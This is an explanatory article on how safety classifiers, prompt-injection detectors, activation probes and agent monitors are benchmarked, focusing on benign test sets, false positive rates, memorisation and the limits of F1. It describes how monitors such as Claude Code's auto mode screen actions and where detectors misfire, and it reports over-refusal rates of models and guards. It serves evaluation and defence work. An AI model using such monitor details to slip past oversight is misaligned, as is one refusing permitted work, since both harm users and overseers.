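# Benchmarks for safety classifiers: benign example sets, memorisation and the limits of a single F1 score

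## What a safety classifier is and how a benchmark scores it

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, guardrail or monitor, is a model that labels a prompt, a reply or a record of an AI agent's actions as harmful or benign. Companies run one alongside a large language model because the model's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. Researchers test a classifier on a benchmark, a collection of examples with known correct labels, and count its mistakes. They summarise these counts in a single figure, usually an F1 score, and engineers compare these scores when choosing a classifier.

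A classifier can let harmful material through or block harmless requests. The second error is easy to make because harmful and harmless text on the same subject use much the same words. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the examples of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds and a security engineer who asks how an exploit works in order to patch it. A benchmark with too few such questions can make a poor classifier look precise.

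### Four kinds of classifier

Content moderation models check the user's prompt, the language model's reply, or both. The pattern goes back to Llama Guard, a 2023 model from Meta that checks prompts and replies against a list of risk categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard that checks only the prompt, before it reaches the language model. The application can then allow, block, log, reroute or escalate the request. HaloGuard 2.0 checks the prompt together with the reply as the reply appears, and gives a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word). It flags the reply when a single token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. The application can then cut the reply off, substitute a safe ending, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer.

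Safety classifiers differ in what they output. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not expose the threshold that converts scores into flags. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that takes a question about safety along with the content and returns one score. The models in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) read a written policy with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. This is slow, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select content for its internal model of this type. Some moderation models also have a middle label, "controversial", as *SalamahBench* (2026) explains, and an evaluator has to count it as either harmful or benign before scoring.

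Prompt injection and jailbreak detectors look for attacks on the language model itself. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, for instance through role-play. A prompt injection is text that hijacks the model's instructions, and attackers often plant it in an email or web page that an agent will later read. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) groups both with plain harmful requests and attempts to extract hidden system information, and calls all of it malicious input. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies an arrangement in which the detector sits in front of the language model, blocks what it flags and forwards the rest.

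Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs, meaning whatever an agent gets back from an email search, a calendar or a bank's records. When a detector flags an output, the system either drops it or stops and asks a human, and Liu counts the task as failed in both cases. In one banking task, the password tool returns the message "Password updated." The detector PIGuard gives that message the maximum score of 1.00, so the task fails even though there was no attack.

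Activation probes differ from the other classifiers in what they read. A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, and not on text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The language model produces those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost. If its score passes a threshold, the developer can run a countermeasure in place of the normal reply. A flag may also mean no more than a second look. In the system that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes, a probe screens all traffic and hands suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm from the probe costs some computation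 but does not by itself refuse the user. (The categories overlap: Fomin's injection detectors are probes too.)

Monitors of agent traces read a sequence of actions. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for these monitors, the monitor reads a completed run and labels it safe or unsafe. Other monitors intervene while the agent is working. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks shell commands, web fetches and other risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it might contain persuasive excuses, and the tool outputs because they might contain injections. If the monitor flags an action, the action does not run, and the agent receives a refusal with an instruction to find a safer approach.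 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. A separate probe in the same product scans tool outputs for injections. When it flags one, it only adds a warning to what the agent reads.

### Three uses of labelled data

Developers need labelled examples to train a classifier, to set its threshold and to test it, and they need benign examples each time.

Benign training examples teach a classifier what not to flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic prototype that withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of jailbreak attempts but refused too many harmless queries to be practical. To reduce such refusals, Anthropic trains these classifiers partly on a fixed set of benign queries from a contractor. Of the roughly 1.26 million prompts used to train HaloGuard 1.0, 35% are harmful, 17% are ordinary requests, and 48% are hard negatives, which are benign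 examples that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording.

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. The examples used to choose the threshold form the validation or calibration set. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They did not use an attack set in this calculation. Kramár and colleagues used both attacks and benign prompts, and weighted the errors. They wanted almost never to flag ordinary users, so they counted a given error rate on ordinary benign prompts ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks, and twenty-five times as much as the same rate on hard negatives.

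The test set measures the trained classifier's performance and should share no examples with the training and validation sets. A classifier that has already seen the test examples, or close copies of them, may recognise them from memory, which is called memorisation. Kramár and colleagues put each prompt in only one split and also varied the type of material between splits. Their ordinary short prompts for training include traffic from one Google product, while those for validation and testing draw on a different one. Of these, the validation prompts are all non-coding and the test prompts are all coding. Only the test set contains extremely long benign prompts, which average over 900,000 tokens.

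A test needs benign examples, because without them a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score. Liu left two published injection detectors out of the main comparison because they flagged every benign passage from GitHub README files (the introductory pages of software projects). *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for agent monitors, includes a pattern-matching monitor that catches 86% of rogue runs but also flags 78% of benign ones.

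The same caution applies to a result in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, each with one clearly dangerous command planted among the approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The earlier engineering post covers benign actions, and reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of them in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, so the two figures may not describe exactly the same system.

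### From counts to scores

Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and a classifier flags 900 of the harmful ones and 50 of the benign ones. A table of the four possible outcomes, the confusion matrix, records everything that happened:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 50 false positives (FP) | 950 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |

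The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | What it measures | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of harmful examples that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign examples that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 950 = 94.7% |
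| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,800 / 1,950 = 0.923 |
| Prevalence | Share of all examples that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 1,000 / 2,000 = 50% |

Some authors report the false negative rate instead of recall. This is the share of harmful examples that the classifier misses, which is 10% here. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.

Recall uses only the harmful row of the confusion matrix and the FPR uses only the benign row, so an evaluator can measure them on two unrelated collections. Anthropic did this for auto mode, measuring the FPR of 0.4% on the 10,000 ordinary tool calls and a false negative rate of 17% on 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with prevalence even when the classifier does not. The best monitor in *StepShield* has 95.4% recall and an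 FPR of 5.6%, close to the worked example, but its precision is about 60% because only 8.1% of the runs in that test are rogue.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on prevalence because precision does. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is, so a classifier can't get a high F1 through recall alone when benign examples are plentiful. On the benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, a classifier that flags everything has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.667. If the benign prompts were removed, its precision would rise to 100% and its F1 to 1.

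Every figure in the example holds for one threshold. Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag less, so recall and the FPR both fall or stay the same. The threshold in use, with the recall and FPR it produces, is the operating point. Anthropic's auto mode shows how large this trade-off can be, although it uses a second round of checking instead of a threshold change. The fast first stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower second stage reduces wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. A language model that only answers yes or no when asked whether a prompt is harmful has no threshold to adjust, so it has a single operating point.

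AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one (ties count half). Random scores would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups completely. Computing AUROC requires the score of each prompt, so the confusion matrix above is not enough. Fomin uses it as the main measure for probes, under its other common name, AUC.

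Before comparing two published figures, a reader has to check what each one counts. An FPR per tool output differs from an FPR per task. ProtectAI v2, another of the detectors in Liu's study, flags 30.1% of benign outputs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. A task involves several outputs and a single flag is enough to stop it, so the detector would stop 69.1% of the tasks. The meaning of "positive" can also vary. It normally means harmful, but *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) treats safe runs as the positive class because the goal is to find them among a monitor's alarms. Papers on this subject also call false positives over-refusal, over-defense or overtriggering.

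F1 is still the usual headline score. OpenAI reports F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard on two public moderation sets without an FPR for either. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports macro-averaged F1, a plain average of separate F1 scores, for every benchmark it uses, and calls this the standard protocol. But a high F1 score does not rule out a serious fault. Shire and Kim found a detector that scored above 0.98 on held-out data from its own benchmark but flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. They built that set as a stress test, so that share does not estimate the error rate in ordinary traffic, but the F1 score did not reveal the problem at all. The gap raises the questions of whether the benign examples behind any benchmark result can be trusted and what the headline score fails to show.

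## Where benign test examples come from

The same classifier can flag 1% of one collection of benign text and 80% of another, so a reader needs to know which text a false positive rate was measured on and where it came from. Evaluators take benign examples from public instruction datasets and real user traffic. They also write difficult examples by hand, generate them with language models, rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones, or fill in templates.

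### Public instruction datasets

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests and answers that developers use to train chatbots. An OpenAI model generated the requests in Stanford's Alpaca, employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly-15K, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. These collections are free, large and mostly harmless, so evaluators often treat every request in them as benign without checking.

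A low FPR on such data shows that a classifier rarely flags everyday requests. It is little evidence of how the classifier handles difficult ones, because few requests in the data come close to a harmful topic. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OR-Bench* that a random sample of prompts from standard datasets produces very few refusals.

A low false positive rate can also come from a classifier that rarely flags anything. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compares three guards on 805 requests from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Llama Guard flagged 11 of them (1.4%), while JBShield and GradSafe flagged one each. The paper attributes the two lower rates to more permissive detection rules, since Llama Guard also stopped more attacks.

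Tests of mathematics, science and programming can also miss a defence's tendency to make a model refuse harmless questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports results for two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, that add protective text to the prompt. With either one, the language model refused fewer than 1% of questions from three such tests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Self-Reminder raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points and RPO raised it by 16.

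### Real user traffic

Traffic from a product gives the most direct estimate of how often a classifier will flag benign queries from that product's users, but the estimate may not carry over to other products. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of one guard flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of benign text queries, but at most 0.6% of benign queries in multimodal traffic. On XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of deliberately difficult prompts, the same guard's average rate ranged from 6% to 15%.

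Private traffic is hard for outsiders to check. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the Gemini traffic they studied, but other researchers still cannot rerun the test. Anthropic measured auto mode's false positive rate on tool calls by its own employees, whose work may differ from customers'. Public conversations can also carry restrictions, and the licence of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, forbids republishing the text. Shire and Kim therefore replaced that text in their released benchmark with a digital fingerprint of each prompt, and included a script that restores the prompts from a licensed copy.

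Real traffic also contains some harmful requests, and usually nobody has labelled them. If an evaluator treats all traffic as benign, each harmful request that the classifier correctly flags counts as a false positive. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect classifier would appear to have an FPR of 0.1%, which is the entire refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat. Using another classifier to filter out suspicious conversations would also remove harmless ones that classifiers tend to misjudge, which would make the test too easy.

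The average can also hide a serious problem. If 1% of messages concern computer security and a classifier flags half of those and nothing else, its FPR on the traffic is only 0.5%, but a security engineer would find the product close to unusable.

### Hard negatives written by people

Hard negatives address this problem by focusing on requests a classifier is likely to misjudge. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a harmless second meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others use figures of speech, or put a violent verb in a harmless setting such as a video game. The remaining types include definitions, historical events, nonsensical questions about discrimination, and private details of fictional characters.

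The suite also has 200 unsafe prompts, which the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. "Kill a Python process", for instance, became "kill a person". Every prompt is a single English sentence. The researchers varied the vocabulary and syntax within each type because earlier work had linked test cases that were too alike to unstable results.

XSTest was built to measure refusals by chatbots, and its original results are now out of date. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. By 2024, according to Cui and colleagues, newer models such as Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish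 between them.

Safety classifiers still make mistakes on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts, a false positive rate (FPR) of 4.8%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a newer guard, LR-Guard. The developers trained both guards on a dataset other than XSTest. Some language models also have trouble with XSTest. In *Beyond the Prompt*, an undefended diffusion language model refused 12.2% of the XSTest prompts, and the paper's defence raised this to 15.6%.

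A low FPR on XSTest shows that a classifier does not flag a sentence merely because it contains a word like "kill". But XSTest's questions are clearly safe once the reader understands them. A nurse's question about overdose thresholds is harder to classify, because the subject is dangerous and only the purpose is harmless. XSTest is also entirely in English and contains no long messages. It has been public since 2023, so a developer may have trained on it or on close imitations.

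### Hard negatives written by language models

Writing hard negatives by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models to generate them. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, for 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, they had Mixtral rewrite each remaining prompt as five prompts that should be harmless but sound risky. Three other models then classified every rewritten prompt, and the researchers kept those that a majority labelled safe.

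The judges sometimes rejected a harmless prompt because of a keyword. To recover these, the researchers had a model without safety moderation answer the rejected prompts, and kept the prompts whose answers the judges rated safe. The benchmark has 80,000 benign prompts, plus 600 harmful ones to identify models that answer everything.

Some of the 80,000 prompts are probably harmful. Measured against expert labels, the judges accepted 16% of harmful prompts and 96% of safe ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were harmful, the judges would accept 16 of them and 864 of the 900 safe ones, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. Cui and colleagues consider 10% an upper limit for the share of harmful prompts before judging, so 1.8% is a cautious estimate.

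The benchmark's best-known subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. Because the prompts were selected this way, refusal rates on the subset are likely to be high and do not estimate how often a model refuses ordinary users. The subset may also contain a larger share of harmful prompts mislabelled as benign, since models have good reason to refuse those.

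Results on OR-Bench can differ widely. In *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a false refusal rate of 35% on 400 OR-Bench prompts for a different guard, but that figure counts every unanswered prompt, including those refused by the language model behind the guard. To compare such figures, a reader needs to know which errors they count and whether the prompts come from the full benchmark or the hard subset.

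NotInject is a smaller set for prompt injection detectors. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked for words, such as "ignore", that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words from the list, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. The model checked the sentences for possible injections, and people reviewed them. In the original tests, each of the four open-source detectors flagged more than 40% of the set.

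In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the 113 three-word sentences with 3,978 ordinary benign prompts. They then removed the trigger words and reran the detectors.

| Detector | FPR on ordinary prompts | FPR with three trigger words | FPR after removing the trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
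| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words explain most of ProtectAI's extra errors but only a small part of LakeraGuard's. With those words removed, LakeraGuard still flagged these sentences at five times the rate it flagged ordinary prompts. Something else in the sentences must set it off, possibly GPT-4o-mini's writing style or the broken grammar left by the missing words.

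Text from a language model carries that model's style, which can inflate the score of a classifier trained on text from the same model. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had GPT-4o write harmless requests that contain NotInject's trigger words, for applications such as travel booking and programming. They trained their own detector, CaptureGuard, on examples from the same process. It flagged at most 2.1% of the test prompts made this way but about 21% of NotInject. They acknowledge that their data may reflect GPT-4o's style. Li and Liu gave their own detector a similar advantage on NotInject, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and 1,000 of the detector's benign training examples from the same instructions.

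The subject of the generated text matters too. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the harmless Python requests in CAPTURE and 82% of the harmless travel requests, although GPT-4o wrote both sets.

### Benign twins of harmful prompts

A benign twin keeps the subject of a harmful prompt but changes its purpose. XSTest builds each safe and unsafe pair from the safe prompt, whereas Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the harmful one in *POLY-GUARD*. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education, and had language models with few restrictions write examples that break each rule. They then used what they call detoxification prompting to produce a version that stays on the subject but obeys the rule. The dataset has more than 100,000 examples.

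Both twins concern the same subject, so a classifier that reacts only to the subject will treat them alike. One that flags the harmful twins and passes the benign ones is responding to some other difference between them. Checking for this requires recall as well as the FPR. Azure Content Safety, one of the 19 guards in the study, had a recall of 0% on the finance examples, so a low FPR there would only mean that it flags almost nothing.

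If benign prompts made by rewriting harmful ones keep signs of the rewriting, a classifier can separate the pairs by those signs instead of by the purpose of the request. When Cui and colleagues first asked Mixtral to make harmful prompts safe, it often moved the scene into a film or added words such as "safe" and "legal". One result asked for the steps to make a bomb in compliance with legal regulations. The researchers had to forbid these changes in their instructions.

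Twins can produce fewer errors than other hard negatives. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard's false refusal rate was 26% on 100 benign prompts matched to harmful ones and 35% on OR-Bench. A system prompt that encouraged the language model to refuse gave rates of 39% on the matched prompts and 86% on OR-Bench. Neither set resembles ordinary traffic, in which few messages have a harmful counterpart.

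### PIDS-Bench and its template text

Shire and Kim combined several of these sources in PIDS-Bench, their benchmark for prompt injection detectors. Its main collection has 16,637 benign rows across the training, validation and test data.

| Source of the benign rows | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7,952 | 48% |
| ChatBot Instructions | 4,961 | 30% |
| Templates | 1,831 | 11% |
| OpenAssistant | 1,317 | 8% |
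| Dolly-15K | 576 | 3% |

A template is a fixed pattern that an evaluator fills with different words. Templates produce many examples with near-certain labels, but the examples resemble one another. A low FPR on template text may therefore show only that the classifier has learned a few patterns. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on the template-derived part of the test data and 0.983 on the rest. Only 133 of the 1,848 benign test rows come from templates, so most of the template-derived rows are attacks.

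The rows from public datasets are partly synthetic as well. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each original between one and three times, and the benchmark contains only the rewritten versions. Each version kept its original's label, and Shire and Kim did not check these labels as closely as those of their difficult examples. The FPR on this ordinary text therefore measures how often a classifier flags benign requests in GPT-4o-mini's wording.

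The difficult examples are a separate set of 1,472 prompts. They cover subjects such as security and system prompts, and share many words with injections. Of these, 872 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly-15K. Shire and Kim selected them by subject, regardless of whether any detector flagged them. The other 600 were written for the benchmark as worst cases, in eight groups such as attack analysis and role-play. To test the effect of format, the researchers also made three versions of each of 333 difficult prompts: one wrapped in JSON (a data format that software tools use), one surrounded by other text, and one with an added opening that looks like a system prompt.

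The table gives the FPR on each set for the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. One is a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, and the other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are small language models.

| Benign text | Word-frequency model | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Difficult prompts from public sources | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
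| Difficult prompts written for the benchmark | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Difficult prompts in a changed format | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |

Labelling errors cannot explain rates this high. In a sample of 200 difficult prompts, Shire confirmed 197 as benign, and a second person who had not seen those labels agreed on all but one. The imitation system prompt caused the most false positives, with an FPR of 92% for DeBERTa. But DeBERTa already flagged 38% of the difficult prompts in their original form, so the last row does not isolate the effect of format.

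Changing the subject had less predictable effects. Shire and Kim tested 250 benign texts from each of four specialised fields. DistilBERT flagged 0.2% of the medical texts, 1.0% of the financial ones and 2.9% of the code, but 25.4% of the legal ones. The legal figure is an average over five training runs whose results differed widely. The word-frequency model performed similarly, flagging 25.2% of the legal texts and at most 1.2% of those in any other field.

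Even among difficult prompts selected in the same way, the error rate varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly-15K. Prompts with instructions such as "act as a..." caused more errors than others, but this did not fully explain the differences between the collections. An evaluator who had used only Dolly-15K would have greatly underestimated how often DeBERTa flags benign prompts.

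Shire and Kim also tried to correct the detectors by adding 419 hard negatives to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public sources. The added examples were much more similar to the prompts written for the benchmark, so the detector may have learned to recognise a style. The public prompts are better evidence here because they are closer to what users write.

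The source of the prompts can reverse a comparison between products. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8% of the difficult prompts from public sources and 41% of those written for the benchmark. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 24% and 10% respectively.

### Separate rates in the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept four benign sets apart when they tested their cyberattack probes.

| Benign set | Source | In the training data? | Test prompts |
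|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | User traffic, Gemini training data and other prompts unrelated to cyberattacks | Yes | 33,132 |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions that experts chose and labelled | Yes | About 149 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious | Yes | About 61 |
| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests from users, combined with public code | No | 812 |

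The paper does not give the sizes of the two hard-negative test sets. The figures of 149 and 61 are inferred from the published percentages, nearly all of which correspond to whole numbers of prompts at those sizes. If the multi-turn set has 61 conversations, each one changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

The long prompts are partly artificial. The researchers took coding requests from the short test set, asked Gemini to name related software projects, and placed the code of those projects before or after each request. Training on such long prompts would have been expensive, so they used them to test whether probes trained on short text still work on long text.

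The researchers used the weighting from their threshold choice to compare classifiers by a single number as well:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

In the weighted error, each ordinary benign set has a weight of 50, each attack set has a weight of 5 and each hard-negative set has a weight of 2. The test data contain two ordinary sets, five attack sets and two hard-negative sets, so the weights add up to 129. Hard negatives account for only 4 of the 129, so flagging all of them instead of none would raise a probe's weighted error by about 3 percentage points. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so they did not influence the choice of threshold.

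The published averages do not quite match this formula. Recalculating them from the separate rates closely reproduces the published values if attacks have a weight of 2 instead of 5. With the stated weights, the probe that the researchers selected for further work would have an error of about 4.2%, but the paper reports 2.64%. The rates for each set are easier to interpret because they do not depend on the weights once the threshold is fixed.

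| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Long ordinary prompts | Published weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Standard attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
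| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

(AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs. The two Gemini models in the table read the prompt and answer whether it is harmful.)

All six classifiers flagged about 1% or less of ordinary short prompts, but their results on other prompts differed widely. The MultiMax probe would look acceptable on every short set, but it flagged 82% of the long benign prompts. Each of its 20 components, called heads, contributes the score of its highest-scoring token, so a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has many more chances to produce a high score. The standard attention probe averages over tokens, and it flagged none of the long benign prompts. It also missed 88% of the long attacks, so its perfect FPR there came largely from rarely flagging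 long prompts at all.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error in the table, even though it has the highest error rates on both sets of hard negatives, because hard negatives are given a low weight. A company whose customers work in computer security might choose differently.

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave attacks a weight of 1. The selected type of probe then flagged only 2.0% of the short hard negatives and 1.6% of the multi-turn ones. But it missed 70% of the attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, compared with 42% under the later weighting. The researchers raised the weight because probes were missing too many attacks.

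## How a classifier can memorise its benign examples, and how to tell

Extra training on hard negatives greatly improved Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector on prompts of the same style, but hardly helped on prompts from public sources. Memorisation typically produces this pattern, with a low FPR on benign text that resembles the training data and a much higher FPR on other benign text. But new text can simply be harder to classify, so a gap between two test sets does not prove memorisation.

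### What a classifier can recognise instead of harm

A classifier may pass a benign test example because the example has something in common with its training data. The overlap can be as narrow as one string or as broad as a whole collection, and each case needs a different precaution when the evaluator splits the data into training and test sets.

| What the classifier recognises | Benign example | What must stay on one side of the split |
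|---|---|---|
| Exact text | A stock instruction that occurs in two public datasets | All identical strings |
| Near-duplicate | Two rewrites of the same Alpaca request | All versions of one original |
| Task template | "Read this file and pay the bill", with various files and amounts | All examples of that task |
| Source dataset | Emails from the Enron corpus | The whole dataset |

Exact copies get into test sets by accident when public collections share material. Fomin searched 18 datasets and found 10.5% exact duplicates between them. All the duplicates were benign prompts, including common instructional phrases and email headers, and no attack appeared in more than one dataset. This kind of copying therefore makes the FPR look better than it is but doesn't affect recall.

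A search for identical strings misses near-duplicates, such as the rewritten requests in PIDS-Bench. If one version of a request were in the training set and another in the test set, the search would not match them, but the classifier would already have been trained on essentially the same request.

Developers can also carry information from the test set to the classifier. They try a version, check its score, change something, and keep whichever version scored best. No test prompt enters the training data, but the version they keep scored best partly because it happened to suit the test prompts. Suppose ten versions would each get 85% of all possible prompts right, and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will score on average about 93% on a test of 50 prompts, but under 86% on a test of 5,000.

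*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores from 0.72 to 0.92 for eight versions of its attack detector, all tested on one set of 50 prompts written by a language model. Each score is at the threshold that worked best on those same prompts. The final version scored 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65.

The final version's best F1 was 0.714, with a false positive rate of 53%, on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. A classifier that flagged everything would score 0.667 on this set. The two sets differ in content, so tuning may not explain the whole drop. The researchers present the small set as a guide for design decisions and warn against choosing a threshold on the final test set.

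### How much a linear classifier can store

The fewer examples there are, the easier they are to memorise, and for a linear classifier the limit is known exactly. Such a classifier multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the example if the total is positive. Many activation probes work this way. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples as harmful or benign. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier can reproduce exactly this many of them:

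C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

The theorem, known as the function-counting theorem, assumes that the examples are in general position, meaning that in any set of d or fewer examples, none is a weighted sum of the others. Activations from different prompts normally meet this condition, but exact duplicates do not. No classifier can give identical inputs different labels.

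The proof adds one example at a time. Each labelling the classifier could already fit can be extended with at least one label for the new example. Both labels work if the boundary between harmful and benign can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift can then put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings have this property. That gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from C(1, d) = 2, gives the sum.

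When n is no larger than d, the bracket contains every term of its kind. The terms add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the classifier can fit all 2ⁿ labellings. When n is 2d, the bracket contains exactly half of the terms, and the classifier can fit half of all labellings. (A constant added to the weighted sum counts as one more dimension.)

A layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a common choice for probes, produces 4,096 activations. A training set of 400 benign and 400 harmful prompts therefore has far fewer prompts (n = 800) than activations (d = 4,096). Even if an evaluator relabelled all 800 prompts by tossing a coin, some set of weights would still match every label. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the probe detects harm.

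The share of labellings a probe can fit also drops sharply around the limit. A probe with 4,096 inputs can fit more than 99.99% of the possible labellings of 7,800 prompts, half of those for 8,192 prompts, and fewer than one in 100,000 of those for 8,600.

Cover's theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but training won't necessarily settle on weights that merely store the examples. If harmful and benign prompts differ consistently, a simple rule also fits the data, and developers usually penalise large weights to favour simple rules. Kramár and colleagues saw little overfitting in their Gemini probes. Finding out whether a particular classifier has memorised its examples requires experiments with examples that are new in the relevant sense. These experiments matter even more for a fine-tuned language model, which has far more adjustable weights than a linear probe.

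### Repeated tasks in agent benchmarks

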